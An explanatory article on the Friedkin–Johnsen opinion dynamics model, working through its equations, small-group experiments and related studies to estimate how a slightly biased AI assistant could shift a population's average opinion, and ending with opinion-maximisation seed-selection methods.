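# Friedkin–Johnsen opinion dynamics as a model of how AI assistants influence public opinion

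## How the Friedkin–Johnsen model works

The Friedkin–Johnsen model describes mathematically how opinions change in a group whose members listen to one another but stay partly attached to their initial views. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, both at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published it in 1990. It is now a standard model in opinion dynamics, the study of how individual beliefs and collective opinion change together.

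A newer use of the Friedkin–Johnsen model is to study the influence of AI assistants (conversational systems built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok). Suppose one assistant talks to a large part of a population and leans slightly to one side on some question. Its users also talk to each other and to people who never use it, so it can affect opinions indirectly. A persuasion experiment can measure how far one chat moves one person, but working out the eventual effect on average opinion also requires a model of who listens to whom.

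The model represents a person's opinion on one question as a number from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour). This is a substantial simplification. In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field written mainly for physicists, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note that traditional models have mostly left out opinions expressed as written argument, which is the form AI assistants work with. A single number per person is still enough to study which way the average opinion moves.

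### Averaging with an anchor

The Friedkin–Johnsen model builds on a simpler one that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In DeGroot's model, each person replaces their opinion in every round with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, and opinions don't keep swapping back and forth, the group ends in complete agreement.

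Most real groups do not end that way. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, kept the averaging and added a permanent pull towards each person's starting point. In the form most researchers now use, the rule is:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i s_i + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

The left side is person i's opinion in the next round. The first term on the right anchors the person to their innate opinion, s_i, which is the view they start with. The person's stubbornness, λ_i, is the weight from 0 to 1 that this innate opinion gets at every update. The second term is the influence of everyone else. The influence weight w_ij is the share of person i's attention to others that goes to person j, and each person's weights add to 1. Attention need not be mutual, so w_ij can be large while w_ji is zero. A person with λ = 0 averages others' opinions, as in DeGroot's rule, while a person with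 λ = 1 never changes their opinion and is called a fully stubborn agent (or a "zealot" in physics).

The word "innate" is slightly misleading, because a person need not be born with the opinion s. In the 1990 paper, this starting opinion comes from outside conditions, such as the characteristics of the person and of the group. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) adds that it may come from the media or another source of communication. An assistant could therefore enter the model by shaping s or by taking a share of W, the table of influence weights.

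The 1990 version also used a single weight on social influence for the whole group, while later versions, like the formula above, let stubbornness differ from person to person. Notation varies too. Proskurnikov and Tempo's tutorial uses λ for susceptibility, which is 1 minus stubbornness, so a person with a high λ is easily influenced.

### Where opinions settle

The equilibrium is the set of opinions at which further updating changes nothing. To find it, put the same vector x* on both sides of the rule. Write Λ for the table with everyone's stubbornness on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I for the identity matrix:

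x* = Λs + (I − Λ)W x*

(I − (I − Λ)W) x* = Λs

x* = (I − (I − Λ)W)^(-1) Λs

The last step requires the inverse to exist. Boudourides (2026), in *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks*, gives a sufficient condition. Suppose that, starting from any person, we can reach somebody with at least a little stubbornness by moving to someone they listen to, then to someone that person listens to, and so on. Then there is exactly one equilibrium, and opinions converge to it. The condition fails when a group of people who listen only to each other contains nobody with any stubbornness. That group then follows the DeGroot model. Its members may reach agreement, or, if the group consists of two people who each adopt the other's last opinion, they may swap opinions forever.

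Opinions converge quickly when anchors are strong. If everyone has stubbornness of at least 0.5, the largest gap between anyone's current and final opinion at least halves each round, and after ten rounds it is below a thousandth of its original size. Friedkin and Johnsen allow rounds to have unequal lengths, so the formula shows where opinions settle but not how much time they take to settle.

There is a more intuitive way to read the same formula. Expanding the inverse as a series gives:

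x* = Λs + (I − Λ)WΛs + ((I − Λ)W)²Λs + …

The first term is what people get from their own anchors, the second what reaches them from the anchors of those they listen to, the third what arrives through one more intermediary. Now imagine tracing an opinion back to its origin. Start at person i. With probability λ_i, stop there. Otherwise move to one of the people i listens to, choosing person j with probability w_ij, and repeat the procedure from j. Wherever the walk stops, take the innate opinion of the person found there. The average over all possible walks is exactly person i's equilibrium opinion. (Boudourides is careful to call such comparisons an analogy, since nobody's actual opinion wanders about at random.)

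The probability that a walk from person i stops at person j is also the share of i's final opinion that derives from j's starting view, directly or through others. The shares that make up each person's final opinion add to 1. *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) calls the average of j's share over the whole group j's influence centrality. It is the share of the group's average opinion that derives from j's starting view, which is the quantity of interest when j is an AI assistant.

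### A three-person example

For example, three people might each listen equally to the other two, with stubbornness 0.5 and innate opinions of 0, 0.5 and 1. In the first round, person 1 hears an average of 0.75 from the others and gives it half weight, moving to 0.375. Person 3 moves to 0.625, and person 2, in the middle, stays at 0.5. Person 1 has overshot slightly and drops back to about 0.28 in the second round. After a few more rounds of smaller and smaller corrections, the opinions settle at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

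The gap between the two most extreme opinions has shrunk from 1 to 0.4 and will stay there however long the three people talk. If they were less stubborn, they would end up closer together. At stubbornness 0.1, they would settle at about 0.47, 0.5 and 0.53, close to the agreement that DeGroot's rule predicts. A walk that starts at person 1 ends at person 1 with probability 0.6 and at each of the others with probability 0.2, so person 1's final opinion is 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3.

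Next, make person 3 fully stubborn and leave everything else alone.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innate opinion | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equilibrium, everyone at stubbornness 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Equilibrium, person 3 fully stubborn | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.667 |

Persons 1 and 2 each end up with an opinion 0.1 higher, although their innate opinions, their stubbornness and the attention they pay to person 3 have not changed. Their opinions rise because every walk that reaches person 3 now stops there, whereas half of them previously moved on. Person 3's share in each of the others' opinions rises from a fifth to a third, and person 3's share of the group average rises from a third to five ninths.

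### When discussion leaves the average alone

In the first version of the example, the average opinion was 0.5 both before anyone spoke and afterwards. In a group of any size, with any pattern of links, the average equilibrium opinion equals the average innate opinion if influence is symmetric and everyone's innate opinion carries equal weight.

The proof takes a few lines. Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2025), in *Countering Election Sway*, write what they call the classic form of the model, in which the innate opinion always has weight 1 and each link has a strength. Call the strength of the link between i and j c_ij, the same in both directions. At equilibrium

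x_i = (s_i + Σ_j c_ij x_j) / (1 + Σ_j c_ij)

which rearranges to

x_i − s_i = Σ_j c_ij (x_j − x_i)

So each person's final opinion differs from their innate opinion by the sum of the pulls from the people they are tied to. Adding these equations over the whole population counts every link twice, once as i being pulled towards j and once as j being pulled towards i. The two terms are equal and opposite, so they cancel, and the total of the final opinions equals the total of the innate ones.

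Under these conditions, rearranging friendships or social media feeds cannot shift the average opinion as long as the links stay symmetric. It can only change which people end up with similar opinions.

The conditions are also easy to break. Suppose two people listen only to a third person, who divides attention equally between them, and all three have stubbornness 0.5. If the person in the middle starts at 1 and the others start at 0, the person in the middle settles at 2/3 and the others at 1/3. The average rises from 0.33 to 0.44, even though nobody is fully stubborn, because the person in the middle gets the full attention of two people and gives each only half.

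A fully stubborn agent breaks the symmetry more drastically. It pulls on others, but their matching pull on it has no effect, so the two don't cancel. In the three-person example, each link has strength 0.5 in the classic form. When person 3 is fully stubborn at 1, they exert a pull of 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3 on person 1 and 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2 on person 2. The total is 0.5, or 0.167 per person, which equals the rise in the average. An AI assistant that answers millions of people and changes its position for none of them looks much like person 3.

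### Tests on people

Whether the Friedkin–Johnsen model should be applied to assistants depends partly on whether people behave as it predicts. Most models of opinion dynamics have never been tested this way in a laboratory. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022), an empirical study built around an online game, found little direct use of experimental data in the field, either to check predictions or to build models, and attributed this partly to the difficulty of reproducing real interaction under controlled conditions. Ristache and colleagues cite the view of Friedkin and the engineer Francesco Bullo that the Friedkin–Johnsen model is the only such framework to have been tested in a sustained series of experiments on human subjects. Friedkin and Bullo ran many of those experiments themselves, but the scarcity of experiments on other models makes their judgement believable.

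The design has changed little over the years. Researchers randomly assign people to groups of two, three or four and pose a question. Each member privately records an opinion, the group discusses the question until views settle, and each member records a final opinion. Each member then divides 100 units of influence among themselves and the others, according to how much each opinion affected their own.

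Friedkin and colleagues' 2016 study is a large example, in which 30 groups of four undergraduates each discussed 15 issues, producing 450 discussions and 1,800 final opinions. The issues were choice dilemmas, in which a person says how confident they would need to be, from 0 to 100 per cent, before taking a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one with a lower payoff. Discussions lasted 3 to 27 minutes. Starting opinions within groups differed widely, with a median gap of 50 points between the highest and lowest.

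The researchers built the influence table directly from the 100 units. The number of units a person kept set both their stubbornness and the weight they gave their own current opinion in the averaging. Someone who kept 40 units would put a weight of 0.4 on their starting opinion, 0.24 on their own latest opinion and 0.36 on the opinions of others. The researchers then computed the equilibrium without adjusting anything to improve the fit. Predicted and actual final opinions correlated at 0.872, and predicted and actual changes of opinion correlated at 0.811. The second correlation is the more demanding test, because a model that predicted no change would still get many final opinions roughly right. Its square is about 0.66, so the model accounts for about two thirds of the variation in how far people moved.

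These numbers are very good for social science. But when the researchers added the starting opinion to a regression alongside the model's prediction, its coefficient was clearly negative (−0.28), which suggests that people moved somewhat further from their starting opinions than the model predicted. A more serious problem is that people reported who had influenced them after the discussion, when they already knew their own final opinions. Someone who drifted towards a neighbour's view may well credit that neighbour for it. So the experiment is good evidence that final opinions are consistent with weighted averaging around an anchor, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast them beforehand.

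The same study is also evidence against treating stubbornness as a fixed trait. It examined groups over many issues and found that people who had more influence on earlier issues became more closed to influence on later ones. The effect of this accumulated influence grew as the sequence went on. Assuming a constant λ may be harmless for a single question, but probably not over years.

Choice dilemmas have no right answer, but later experiments used questions that do. Bullo (2018), in a set of lecture slides titled *On the Dynamics of Opinions and Influence Systems*, gives an example in which two medical teams work independently on a cure. One team must solve two problems, with chances of success of 0.60 and 0.45, and the other must solve three, with chances of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. The group has to estimate the probability of a cure, which is about 0.74 if all the problems are independent.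 Friedkin and Bullo (2017), in *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences*, report that the model "substantially clarifies" how groups reach the truth on such questions, or abandon it. The averaging rule does not favour correct answers. In the model, a group reaches the truth when the members who can work out the answer hold on to it and the others give them weight, but a confident member with the wrong answer can have just as much influence. A third line of work, on how groups divide up limited resources, used tasks such as recommending the proportions of different food groups in a diet, and Bullo reports that the model helped explain those decisions too.

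This evidence comes from groups much smaller than a national population. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe the model as validated for small and medium-size groups, and in 2018 Bullo still listed larger online experiments among the open directions. Conditions in the experiments also differ from those in a country. Four students around a table all hear each other discuss a question that an experimenter has just posed, and the experimenter can ask each of them about influence a few minutes later. In a country, most people never hear most others, and nobody can ask everyone to hand out 100 units. Researchers would have to infer the influence table from observed opinions, a problem that *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) addresses. Innate opinions are hidden as well, because surveys measure views that years of conversation have already shaped. In May 2026,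 Starnini and colleagues still described connecting data and models more closely as an ongoing effort.

The model seems more reliable on the direction of a change in opinion than on its size. One-way influence shifts an average that two-way influence would leave unchanged. This result follows from the structure of the rule and holds even if the weights are quite inaccurate. Predicting that opinion in some country will move by four points, however, requires values for λ and W that nobody has measured.

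### The main rival: bounded confidence

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, more distant opinions pull harder: with fixed weights, doubling the gap doubles the pull. Even the direction of the predicted effect depends on this assumption, which bounded-confidence models reject. In those models, each person considers only opinions within a certain distance of their own, usually written ε. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) lists two well-known versions alongside Friedkin–Johnsen. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, everyone averages all the opinions within range at once. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, people meet in pairs and move closer only if their opinions are already within range.

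The three-person group can behave very differently under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, applied here with each person's own view counted in the average. The opinions again start at 0, 0.5 and 1. With a threshold of 0.4, nobody is in range of anybody else, so the opinions never change. With a threshold of 0.5, the two extremes each listen to the person in the middle and move to 0.25 and 0.75. All three are then in range of one another, and they agree on 0.5 in the next round. A small increase in the threshold thus turns no movement into complete consensus, whereas Friedkin–Johnsen equilibria shift smoothly as the stubbornness and the weights change. The threshold matters even more for a fully stubborn agent. If its opinion is fixed at 1, it can influence people below 1 − ε only through people in between.

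The small-group experiments do not settle whether people ignore opinions too far from their own. The averaging model fitted well even though starting opinions were often far apart, which counts somewhat against a sharp threshold. But participants reported separately for each issue how much each colleague had influenced them. Anyone who dismissed a colleague's view as too extreme could have reported no influence from that colleague, and the model would then have fitted well even if a threshold existed.

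## The assistant as a participant that never changes its mind

In the three-person example, one member who stopped updating pulled the others' opinions upwards without getting any more of their attention. An AI assistant can be modelled in the same way. Developers set its parameters in training, and ordinary conversations don't change them before the next version comes out. So as a first approximation, we can treat the assistant as a fully stubborn agent with a single position on each question, written ν.

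Each person gives a share a of their attention to others to the assistant, and divides the rest among people as before. This share is the AI weight. If everyone has the same stubbornness and the same AI weight, the equilibrium satisfies

x_i = λ s_i + (1 − λ)[(1 − a) Σ_j w_ij x_j + aν]

An AI weight of 0.05 means that the assistant's answers make up a twentieth of all outside influence on a person, regardless of how much time the person spends with it. The equation covers only what the assistant tells its own users. An AI that edits the messages people send each other, as in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), would change the w_ij x_j terms instead. An assistant that adapts its answers to each user has no single ν.

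### How much of an opinion comes from the assistant

The random walk from the previous section gives the answer. When the walk reaches a person, it stops at that person's innate opinion with probability λ. With probability (1 − λ)a it goes to the assistant and ends there, because the assistant gives no weight to anyone else's opinion. Otherwise it moves on to another person, where the same probabilities apply.

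Since every person offers the same odds, the route makes no difference. All that matters is whether the walk ends at somebody's anchor or at the assistant, and the chance of the assistant is

AI share = (1 − λ)a / (λ + (1 − λ)a)

The AI share is the fraction of a person's equilibrium opinion that comes from the assistant, directly or through other people. Under these assumptions, it is the same for everyone in any network, whether they have two friends or two thousand. The formula also reproduces the three-person example. Persons 1 and 2 had stubbornness 0.5 and gave half their attention to the fully stubborn person 3, which makes the share 0.25/0.75, or a third.

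In a base case with λ = 0.3 and a = 0.05, the chance that the walk goes to the assistant at any one step is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, and the AI share is 0.035/0.335, or 10.4 per cent. This is more than double the assistant's 5 per cent share of attention because conversation between people only passes on opinions that started elsewhere, and in this model opinions start only with people's anchors and the assistant. The walk visits about three people on average before it ends. Only the first visit represents the person's own contact with the assistant, so about two thirds of the AI share arrives through other people.

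### The effect on the average

Suppose influence is symmetric (w_ij = w_ji), so that each person receives as much attention from other people as they give. Averaging the equilibrium equation over the whole population then gives

x̄ = λs̄ + (1 − λ)[(1 − a)x̄ + aν]

and solving for the average opinion x̄ gives

x̄ = s̄ + AI share × (ν − s̄)

Without the assistant, symmetric influence would leave the average opinion at the average innate opinion, s̄. The assistant moves the average towards its own position by a fraction of the gap equal to the AI share. If s̄ is 0.5, the assistant's position is 0.7 and the AI share is 0.104, the average rises by 0.104 × 0.2, from 0.500 to 0.521. It reaches 0.507 after one round and has covered 87 per cent of the distance to 0.521 after five.

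A shift of 0.021 is about two points on a hundred-point scale. The share of people who change sides depends on how many were close to the middle, so it need not be two per cent. The formulas follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of any real assistant, and the inputs of the base case are illustrative.

Two of the assumptions are easy to relax. If some people receive more attention than they give, their innate opinions get more weight in the human part of the average. The formula still works well as long as popular people hold about the same range of views as everyone else.

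Unequal use of the assistant matters more. Suppose half the population has an AI weight of 0.1, the other half never uses the assistant, and everyone listens equally to everyone else. The average AI share is still 10.4 per cent, with 13.6 per cent among users and 7.3 per cent among non-users, so in a mixed population, staying away from the assistant removes less than half of its influence on a person. If users and non-users never talk to each other, the users' share rises to 18.9 per cent, the non-users' share falls to zero, and the average drops slightly to 9.5 per cent.

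When stubbornness or AI weight varies less regularly, one has to solve the full system of equations. Boudourides gives the general solution, which treats fully stubborn agents as a fixed boundary and everyone else as the interior.

### Earlier work on stubborn agents

Most of this mathematics is older than AI assistants. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ghaderi and Srikant, 2012) starts from a game in which each person is penalised for disagreeing with their neighbours and for departing from their own initial opinion. Someone who minimises the total penalty at every step follows the Friedkin–Johnsen averaging rule. The paper then represents each partly stubborn person's anchor as an extra, fully stubborn node, linked only to that person, which holds their initial opinion forever. Everyone's final opinion is an average of these fixed opinions, each weighted by the chance that a random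 walk starting from that person reaches it first. The AI share is this weight in the special case where one fixed node is linked to the whole population.

Ghaderi and Srikant also point out that when there is only one stubborn agent, everyone eventually adopts its opinion. If people had no anchors, even a tiny AI weight would therefore bring the entire population to the assistant's position, ν. With a = 0.05, the gap between the average opinion and ν would take about 14 rounds to halve. Friends who disagree with the assistant would slow this process but not stop it. The limit on the assistant's influence in the base case thus comes entirely from people's attachment to their own starting views.

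*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) treats media sources, political parties and opinion leaders as stubborn agents that, to a first approximation, get no feedback from the public. Ordinary people meet at random, in pairs, and move part of the way towards the person they meet. If the stubborn agents disagree, ordinary people's opinions never settle, because each person keeps being pulled one way and then another. Only their long-run averages are stable. Ercan Yildiz and colleagues (2013) studied stubborn agents in the voter model, in which opinions are either yes or no and people copy a randomly chosen neighbour.

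The most relevant result of Acemoglu and colleagues is that stubborn agents have about the same average influence on most people in large networks where influence circulates quickly and only a small fraction of links lead to those agents. They call this "homogeneous influence". It suggests that an assistant with few users could affect non-users almost as much as it affects users. But ordinary people in their model have no anchors, so a walk can go far through the network before it ends. Anchors shorten walks and keep influence closer to where it enters, which is why non-users in the example above had only about half the AI share of users.

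### Outside media in the Friedkin–Johnsen model

The closest existing analysis of a fixed assistant is about newspapers and television. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) adds outside media sources to a social network and calculates how far they can shift the average opinion. In the classic form of the model, which the paper uses, a person's innate opinion has weight 1 and their ties to other people have total weight d. The source has weight β(d + 1), which is β times the combined weight of the innate opinion and the ties. Its opinion is fixed at (1 + γ)s̄, where s̄ is the average innate opinion and γ, the source's bias, is the fraction by which the source's opinion exceeds that average.

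For regular networks, in which everyone has the same d, the result is exact. A single source that reaches everyone multiplies the average opinion by

1 + γ × β(d + 1) / (β(d + 1) + 1)

The fraction in this expression is the AI share in other notation. It depends only on the weights of the source and the anchor, so friends affect it only through how the source's weight is set. For irregular networks, Out and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds, which move further apart as the gap between the best-connected and least-connected people grows.

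The paper checks these results by simulation on two real networks, from Facebook (4,039 people and 88,234 links) and Wikipedia (7,115 people and 103,689 links). The simulated averages stay close to the formula for regular networks, although neither network is regular, which suggests that the formula still works approximately when links are spread unevenly. The simulations are not evidence about persuasion, because the opinions were random numbers drawn around 0.5 and the simulated people were programmed to follow the averaging rule.

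The source in these simulations has a large influence on final opinions. In the Facebook network, where people have about 44 links on average, one setting (β = 0.025) gives the source only 2.4 per cent of the weight in each update, yet by the regular-network formula it accounts for 53 per cent of final opinions. This is because a person's innate opinion has a weight of 1, and so does each of their 44 friends, which amounts to a stubbornness of about 0.02, compared with 0.3 in the base case above. The classic form thus assumes that having more friends makes a person less stubborn. That assumption may be harmless in other problems, but here it largely determines how much influence the source has.

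### Drift over repeated periods

Out and colleagues then run the process repeatedly. At the start of each period, people adopt their latest opinions as their new innate opinions, and the source moves to a position that is again a fixed percentage above the new average. They suggest reading each period as a new topic of public debate. The effect compounds over the periods, and a single source drives the average close to 1.

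For regular networks, the paper's formula gives the number of periods before the source's own position reaches 1, the top of the scale. In the Facebook setting above, with a bias of 1 per cent, this takes about 130 periods, during which the average rises from 0.5 to 0.99. With a bias of 10 per cent it takes 12, though the average then has to reach only 0.91. The number of periods does not depend on population size.

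The drift to the extreme depends on the source restating its lean relative to the new average each time. The table compares a fixed assistant with one that moves with the average, using the base case with anchors resetting after every period. In one column the assistant stays at 0.7. In the other it starts at 0.7 and stays 40 per cent above the current average, up to a maximum of 1.

| Periods completed | Average opinion, assistant fixed at 0.7 | Average opinion, assistant 40 per cent above the current average |
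|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.614 |
| 10 | 0.634 | 0.752 |
| 20 | 0.678 | 0.918 |
| Long-run limit | 0.7 | 1 |

After one period, the two assistants are indistinguishable. In the long run, the fixed assistant moves the public to its own position, while the other moves the public all the way to the end of the scale. Even the fixed assistant shifts opinion much more than in the base case, because resetting the anchors removes the only thing that limited the shift. The long-term effect therefore depends on whether people's underlying views change or only the opinions they express for now, and on whether the assistant's position stays fixed from one version to the next or moves with the public.

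### Two sources that disagree

Most of the paper concerns two media sources with opposite biases, one above the average opinion and one below it, and each person follows one of them. On a regular network, the net effect is proportional to the difference in size between their audiences, so a 60–40 split has a fifth of the effect of a single source that reaches everyone. If the audiences are equal, the average opinion stays the same in every period.

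The average opinion can stay the same while individual opinions change a lot. Out and colleagues show that when the two sources have equal audiences, people's original opinions have no effect in the limit. Each person's view then depends only on the sources' positions and weight and on the pattern of links. If the sources have a lot of weight, each audience ends up close to its own source's position.

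The balance is also fragile. In one set of simulations, the researchers deleted a random person from each real network to make the number even, then gave each source exactly half the people. The average opinion did not move on matched regular networks, but on the Facebook and Wikipedia networks it went to 0 in some runs and to 1 in others, presumably because one source happened to get the better-connected audience. On regular networks with an odd number of people, a single extra follower was enough to produce an extreme outcome, although it took many periods. These results also depend on both sources restating their biases relative to the latest average.

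The assumption that each person follows one source may fit partisan television better than AI assistants. If everyone used two assistants and split their attention between them in the same proportions, the pair would have the same effect as one assistant holding the weighted average of their positions. The effects of assistants with opposite leans could then cancel out for each individual as well as for the population.

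### What if the source listens too?

Out and colleagues also prove that a single media source that updates its opinion like everyone else can multiply the total of people's opinions by at most 1 + (1 + γ)/n, where n is the population. The effect is negligible when n is large. In a country of a million people with an average opinion of 0.5, a source that starts at 0.7 could raise the average by at most 0.0000007. They conclude that it is essential for the media to face public scrutiny and peer pressure.

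Under symmetric influence, the total of all opinions, which now includes the source's, stays constant. The total of people's opinions can therefore rise only by as much as the source's opinion falls. The source's opinion starts at (1 + γ)s̄ and cannot fall below 0, so the average opinion of the n people can rise by at most (1 + γ)s̄/n.

This is correct, but it doesn't show that every responsive assistant is harmless. The bound holds because the source counts as one symmetric voice among n. Each member of the audience pulls on the source as hard as the source pulls on them, while the source's own starting position has a weight of only 1. With the Facebook numbers above, the audience's combined pull would be about 4,500 times as strong as that of the starting position. The source would give up its position almost completely, and a larger audience would make it do so even faster. Its stubbornness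 would be only 0.0002, so it would have little lasting influence whatever its audience.

Nothing forces an assistant to work like this. Its developer could let it follow public opinion to any degree, regardless of how many users it has. Suppose it keeps a weight κ on its original position and takes the rest from the average opinion of the population. The same algebra as before gives

AI share = κ(1 − λ)a / (λ + κ(1 − λ)a)

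where the AI share now refers to the assistant's original position. The population size does not appear. If the assistant goes halfway to meet the public (κ = 0.5), the AI share in the base case falls from 10.4 to 5.5 per cent, and the average settles at 0.511. That is still more than half of the original shift. At κ = 0.1 the average settles at 0.502. Responsiveness does reduce an assistant's influence, roughly in proportion to how much of its original position it gives up, but it has to give up nearly all of it before the effect becomes negligible.

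### Language models in a bounded-confidence network

All of these results assume that people give the assistant some weight however far its position is from theirs. Li, Su and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics*. They add a language model with a constant opinion to a version of the Hegselmann–Krause model, in which people average only the opinions within a certain distance of their own. They justify the constant opinion by arguing that a user's questions have a negligible effect on the output of a system trained on huge amounts of past data.

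The simulated population has three groups. Non-users listen only to other people. Partial users also listen to the language model if its opinion is within range of their own. Full users adopt the model's opinion and ignore everybody else. A person's influence depends on how many others they are linked to, and the language model gets the highest possible influence because it could in principle reach everyone. People also give a random weight to their own current opinion, which slows changes in their opinions but still lets them drift any distance from where they began.

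Li and colleagues ran 7,986 combinations of settings, each 100 times, varying the size of the three groups, the distance at which people stop listening and the language model's opinion. The average change in opinion correlated significantly only with the language model's opinion, and not with how many people used the model.

The second finding is probably a product of the study's design. The language model's opinion ranged evenly from −1 to 1, the scale in this study, around a neutral starting average. More users would push the average up when the model's opinion was positive and down when it was negative, so the two effects would cancel across all the runs. The Friedkin–Johnsen formula has the same property. The shift equals the AI share times (ν − s̄), so if ν is above s̄ as often as below it, the AI share will not correlate with the shift even though it controls the shift's size.

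Final opinions were more diverse when everyone used the language model partially. Their average standard deviation was 0.370, 38.6 per cent higher than the 0.267 when nobody used it. When everyone relied on it fully, they all ended up with the same opinion. A likely explanation for the increase is that the language model draws in people whose opinions are already close to its own, but not the others. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, by contrast, if everyone listens equally to everyone else, a fixed assistant moves each person by the same amount and leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

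The researchers also tried to counter a language model fixed at −1 by occasionally adding agents with opposite, neutral or random fixed opinions. All three kinds reduced the negative shift, with no significant difference between them. Adding fixed agents on the other side would also pull the average back in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, so this result doesn't depend much on bounded confidence.

The specific numbers deserve little weight because the networks and starting opinions were random, and no data from real users determined how often people consult a language model or when they stop listening to it. Li and colleagues report that diversity was greatest when the ratio of non-users to partial users to full users was roughly 4:12:1. This ratio comes from the best-performing settings of a simulation, and there is no reason to expect it in an actual population.

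## Choosing whom to persuade: opinion maximisation

An AI assistant reaches a very large number of people and shifts each person's opinion a little. Campaigns, by contrast, have traditionally been able to win over only a limited number of people, so they have to work out which people would do the most to shift everyone else's opinions. Computer scientists call this problem opinion maximisation, and they call the people who are won over "seeds".

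### Fixing a few opinions at 1

Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas (2013), in *Opinion maximization in social networks*, posed the opinion maximisation problem for the Friedkin–Johnsen model. A campaign picks k people and fixes their expressed opinions at 1. These people become fully stubborn, and everyone else goes on averaging as before. The campaign chooses them to make total opinion at equilibrium as high as possible, which also maximises the average because the population doesn't change. The paper uses the classic form of the model, with weight 1 on each innate opinion.

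For example, four people might sit in a ring, each with an innate opinion of 0 and ties of strength 1 to two neighbours. The campaign can convert two of them. If it converts two neighbours, the other two settle at 0.5 and the total is 3. If it converts two people who sit opposite each other, the other two settle at 0.67 and the total is 3.33. The second choice is better because each unconverted person has two converted neighbours instead of one.

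With four people there are only six pairs to compare, but with a million people and 50 seeds, the number of possible sets has more than 200 digits. Gionis and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case exactly would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method.

The proof extends the ring example. In a network where everyone has d ties and an innate opinion of 0, a non-seed whose neighbours are all seeds settles at d/(d + 1). A non-seed with any non-seed neighbour settles lower, because that neighbour's innate opinion of 0 also influences it. So the n − k non-seeds reach their highest possible total, (n − k)d/(d + 1), only if every tie has a seed on at least one end. A set of people that touches every tie is called a vertex cover, and deciding whether k people can form one is NP-hard. A method that always found the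 best seeds would also solve that problem.

### Why each further seed adds less

NP-hardness rules out a fast method that is always exact, but a campaign can still get close to the best result. Suppose it already has some seeds and considers adding person j. Total opinion rises by

gain = (1 − x_j) × Σ_i P(i → j)

Here x_j is j's equilibrium opinion before the conversion, and P(i → j) is the probability that a random walk from person i reaches j before it stops at somebody's anchor or at an existing seed. The first factor is how far the conversion moves j's opinion. The sum measures j's influence as the expected number of people whose walks reach j, including j, who counts as 1.

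Both factors shrink as the campaign adds seeds. Existing seeds have pulled j's opinion up, leaving less to gain, and they end some of the walks that would otherwise have reached j. Mathematicians call this kind of diminishing return submodularity. In the ring, the first seed adds 2.14 to the total, a second seed on the opposite side adds 1.19, and the last two add 0.33 each.

Submodularity makes a simple greedy algorithm reliable. The algorithm converts the person who would raise the total opinion most, recalculates everyone's opinion, and repeats until it has k seeds. At any step, adding the best possible set would close the gap between the current total and the best achievable one. Because returns diminish, at least one member of that set would close at least 1/k of the gap alone. The greedy choice closes at least as much, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, at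 most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is always below 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The algorithm therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible gain in any network. In the ring, it finds the best pair.

### Whom the algorithm picks

The greedy algorithm is slow because it must compute a new equilibrium for every candidate at every step, and each equilibrium took 50 to 100 rounds of averaging in the experiments. Gionis and colleagues therefore studied which candidates it chose on small networks, hoping to find a faster rule that would make similar choices.

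In a network of 34 members of a university karate club, the algorithm tended to start with people who had many ties, especially ties to people it had not yet picked. It also tended to pick people with low innate opinions early. The few early picks with high innate opinions were well-connected people whose neighbours had low ones.

The researchers then tested five rules for choosing seeds. One picks the people with the most ties, and another does the same but doesn't count ties to existing seeds. A third uses a random walk that keeps restarting at people with low innate opinions, so it favours people who are both well connected and opposed to the campaign. The other two ignore connections. One picks the people with the lowest innate opinions, and the other picks those with the lowest current opinions.

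The greedy algorithm did best on the networks of the karate club, the characters of *Les Misérables* and a group of 62 dolphins, with random innate opinions in each. The three rules that use connections came close behind. The lowest-opinion rules did worst when there were few seeds, but the differences were small throughout.

The differences were larger on two networks of co-authors, bibsonomy (45,329 researchers) and dblp (635,585). The imaginary campaign promoted data mining, and a researcher's innate opinion was the fraction of listed data-mining keywords that appeared in the tags or titles of their papers. On bibsonomy, the random-walk rule clearly beat both rules based on counting ties. On dblp, all three performed almost identically, because the best-connected researchers there also tended to have low innate opinions. The lowest-opinion rules did very badly on both networks. Gionis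 and colleagues did not run the greedy algorithm on these networks, so the results show how the faster rules compare with one another, but not how close any of them came to the best possible set.

### Changing innate opinions or ties instead

The best people to target depend on what the campaign changes about them. Suppose it raises their innate opinions to 1 but leaves them as open to others as before. Under symmetric influence, the classic form keeps total final opinion equal to total innate opinion, so converting person i adds 1 − s_i, whoever their friends are. The best choice is therefore the k people with the lowest innate opinions, which is one of the rules that failed on the co-authorship networks. Adding or removing ties still does not change the total, unless the campaign has also fixed some expressed opinions.

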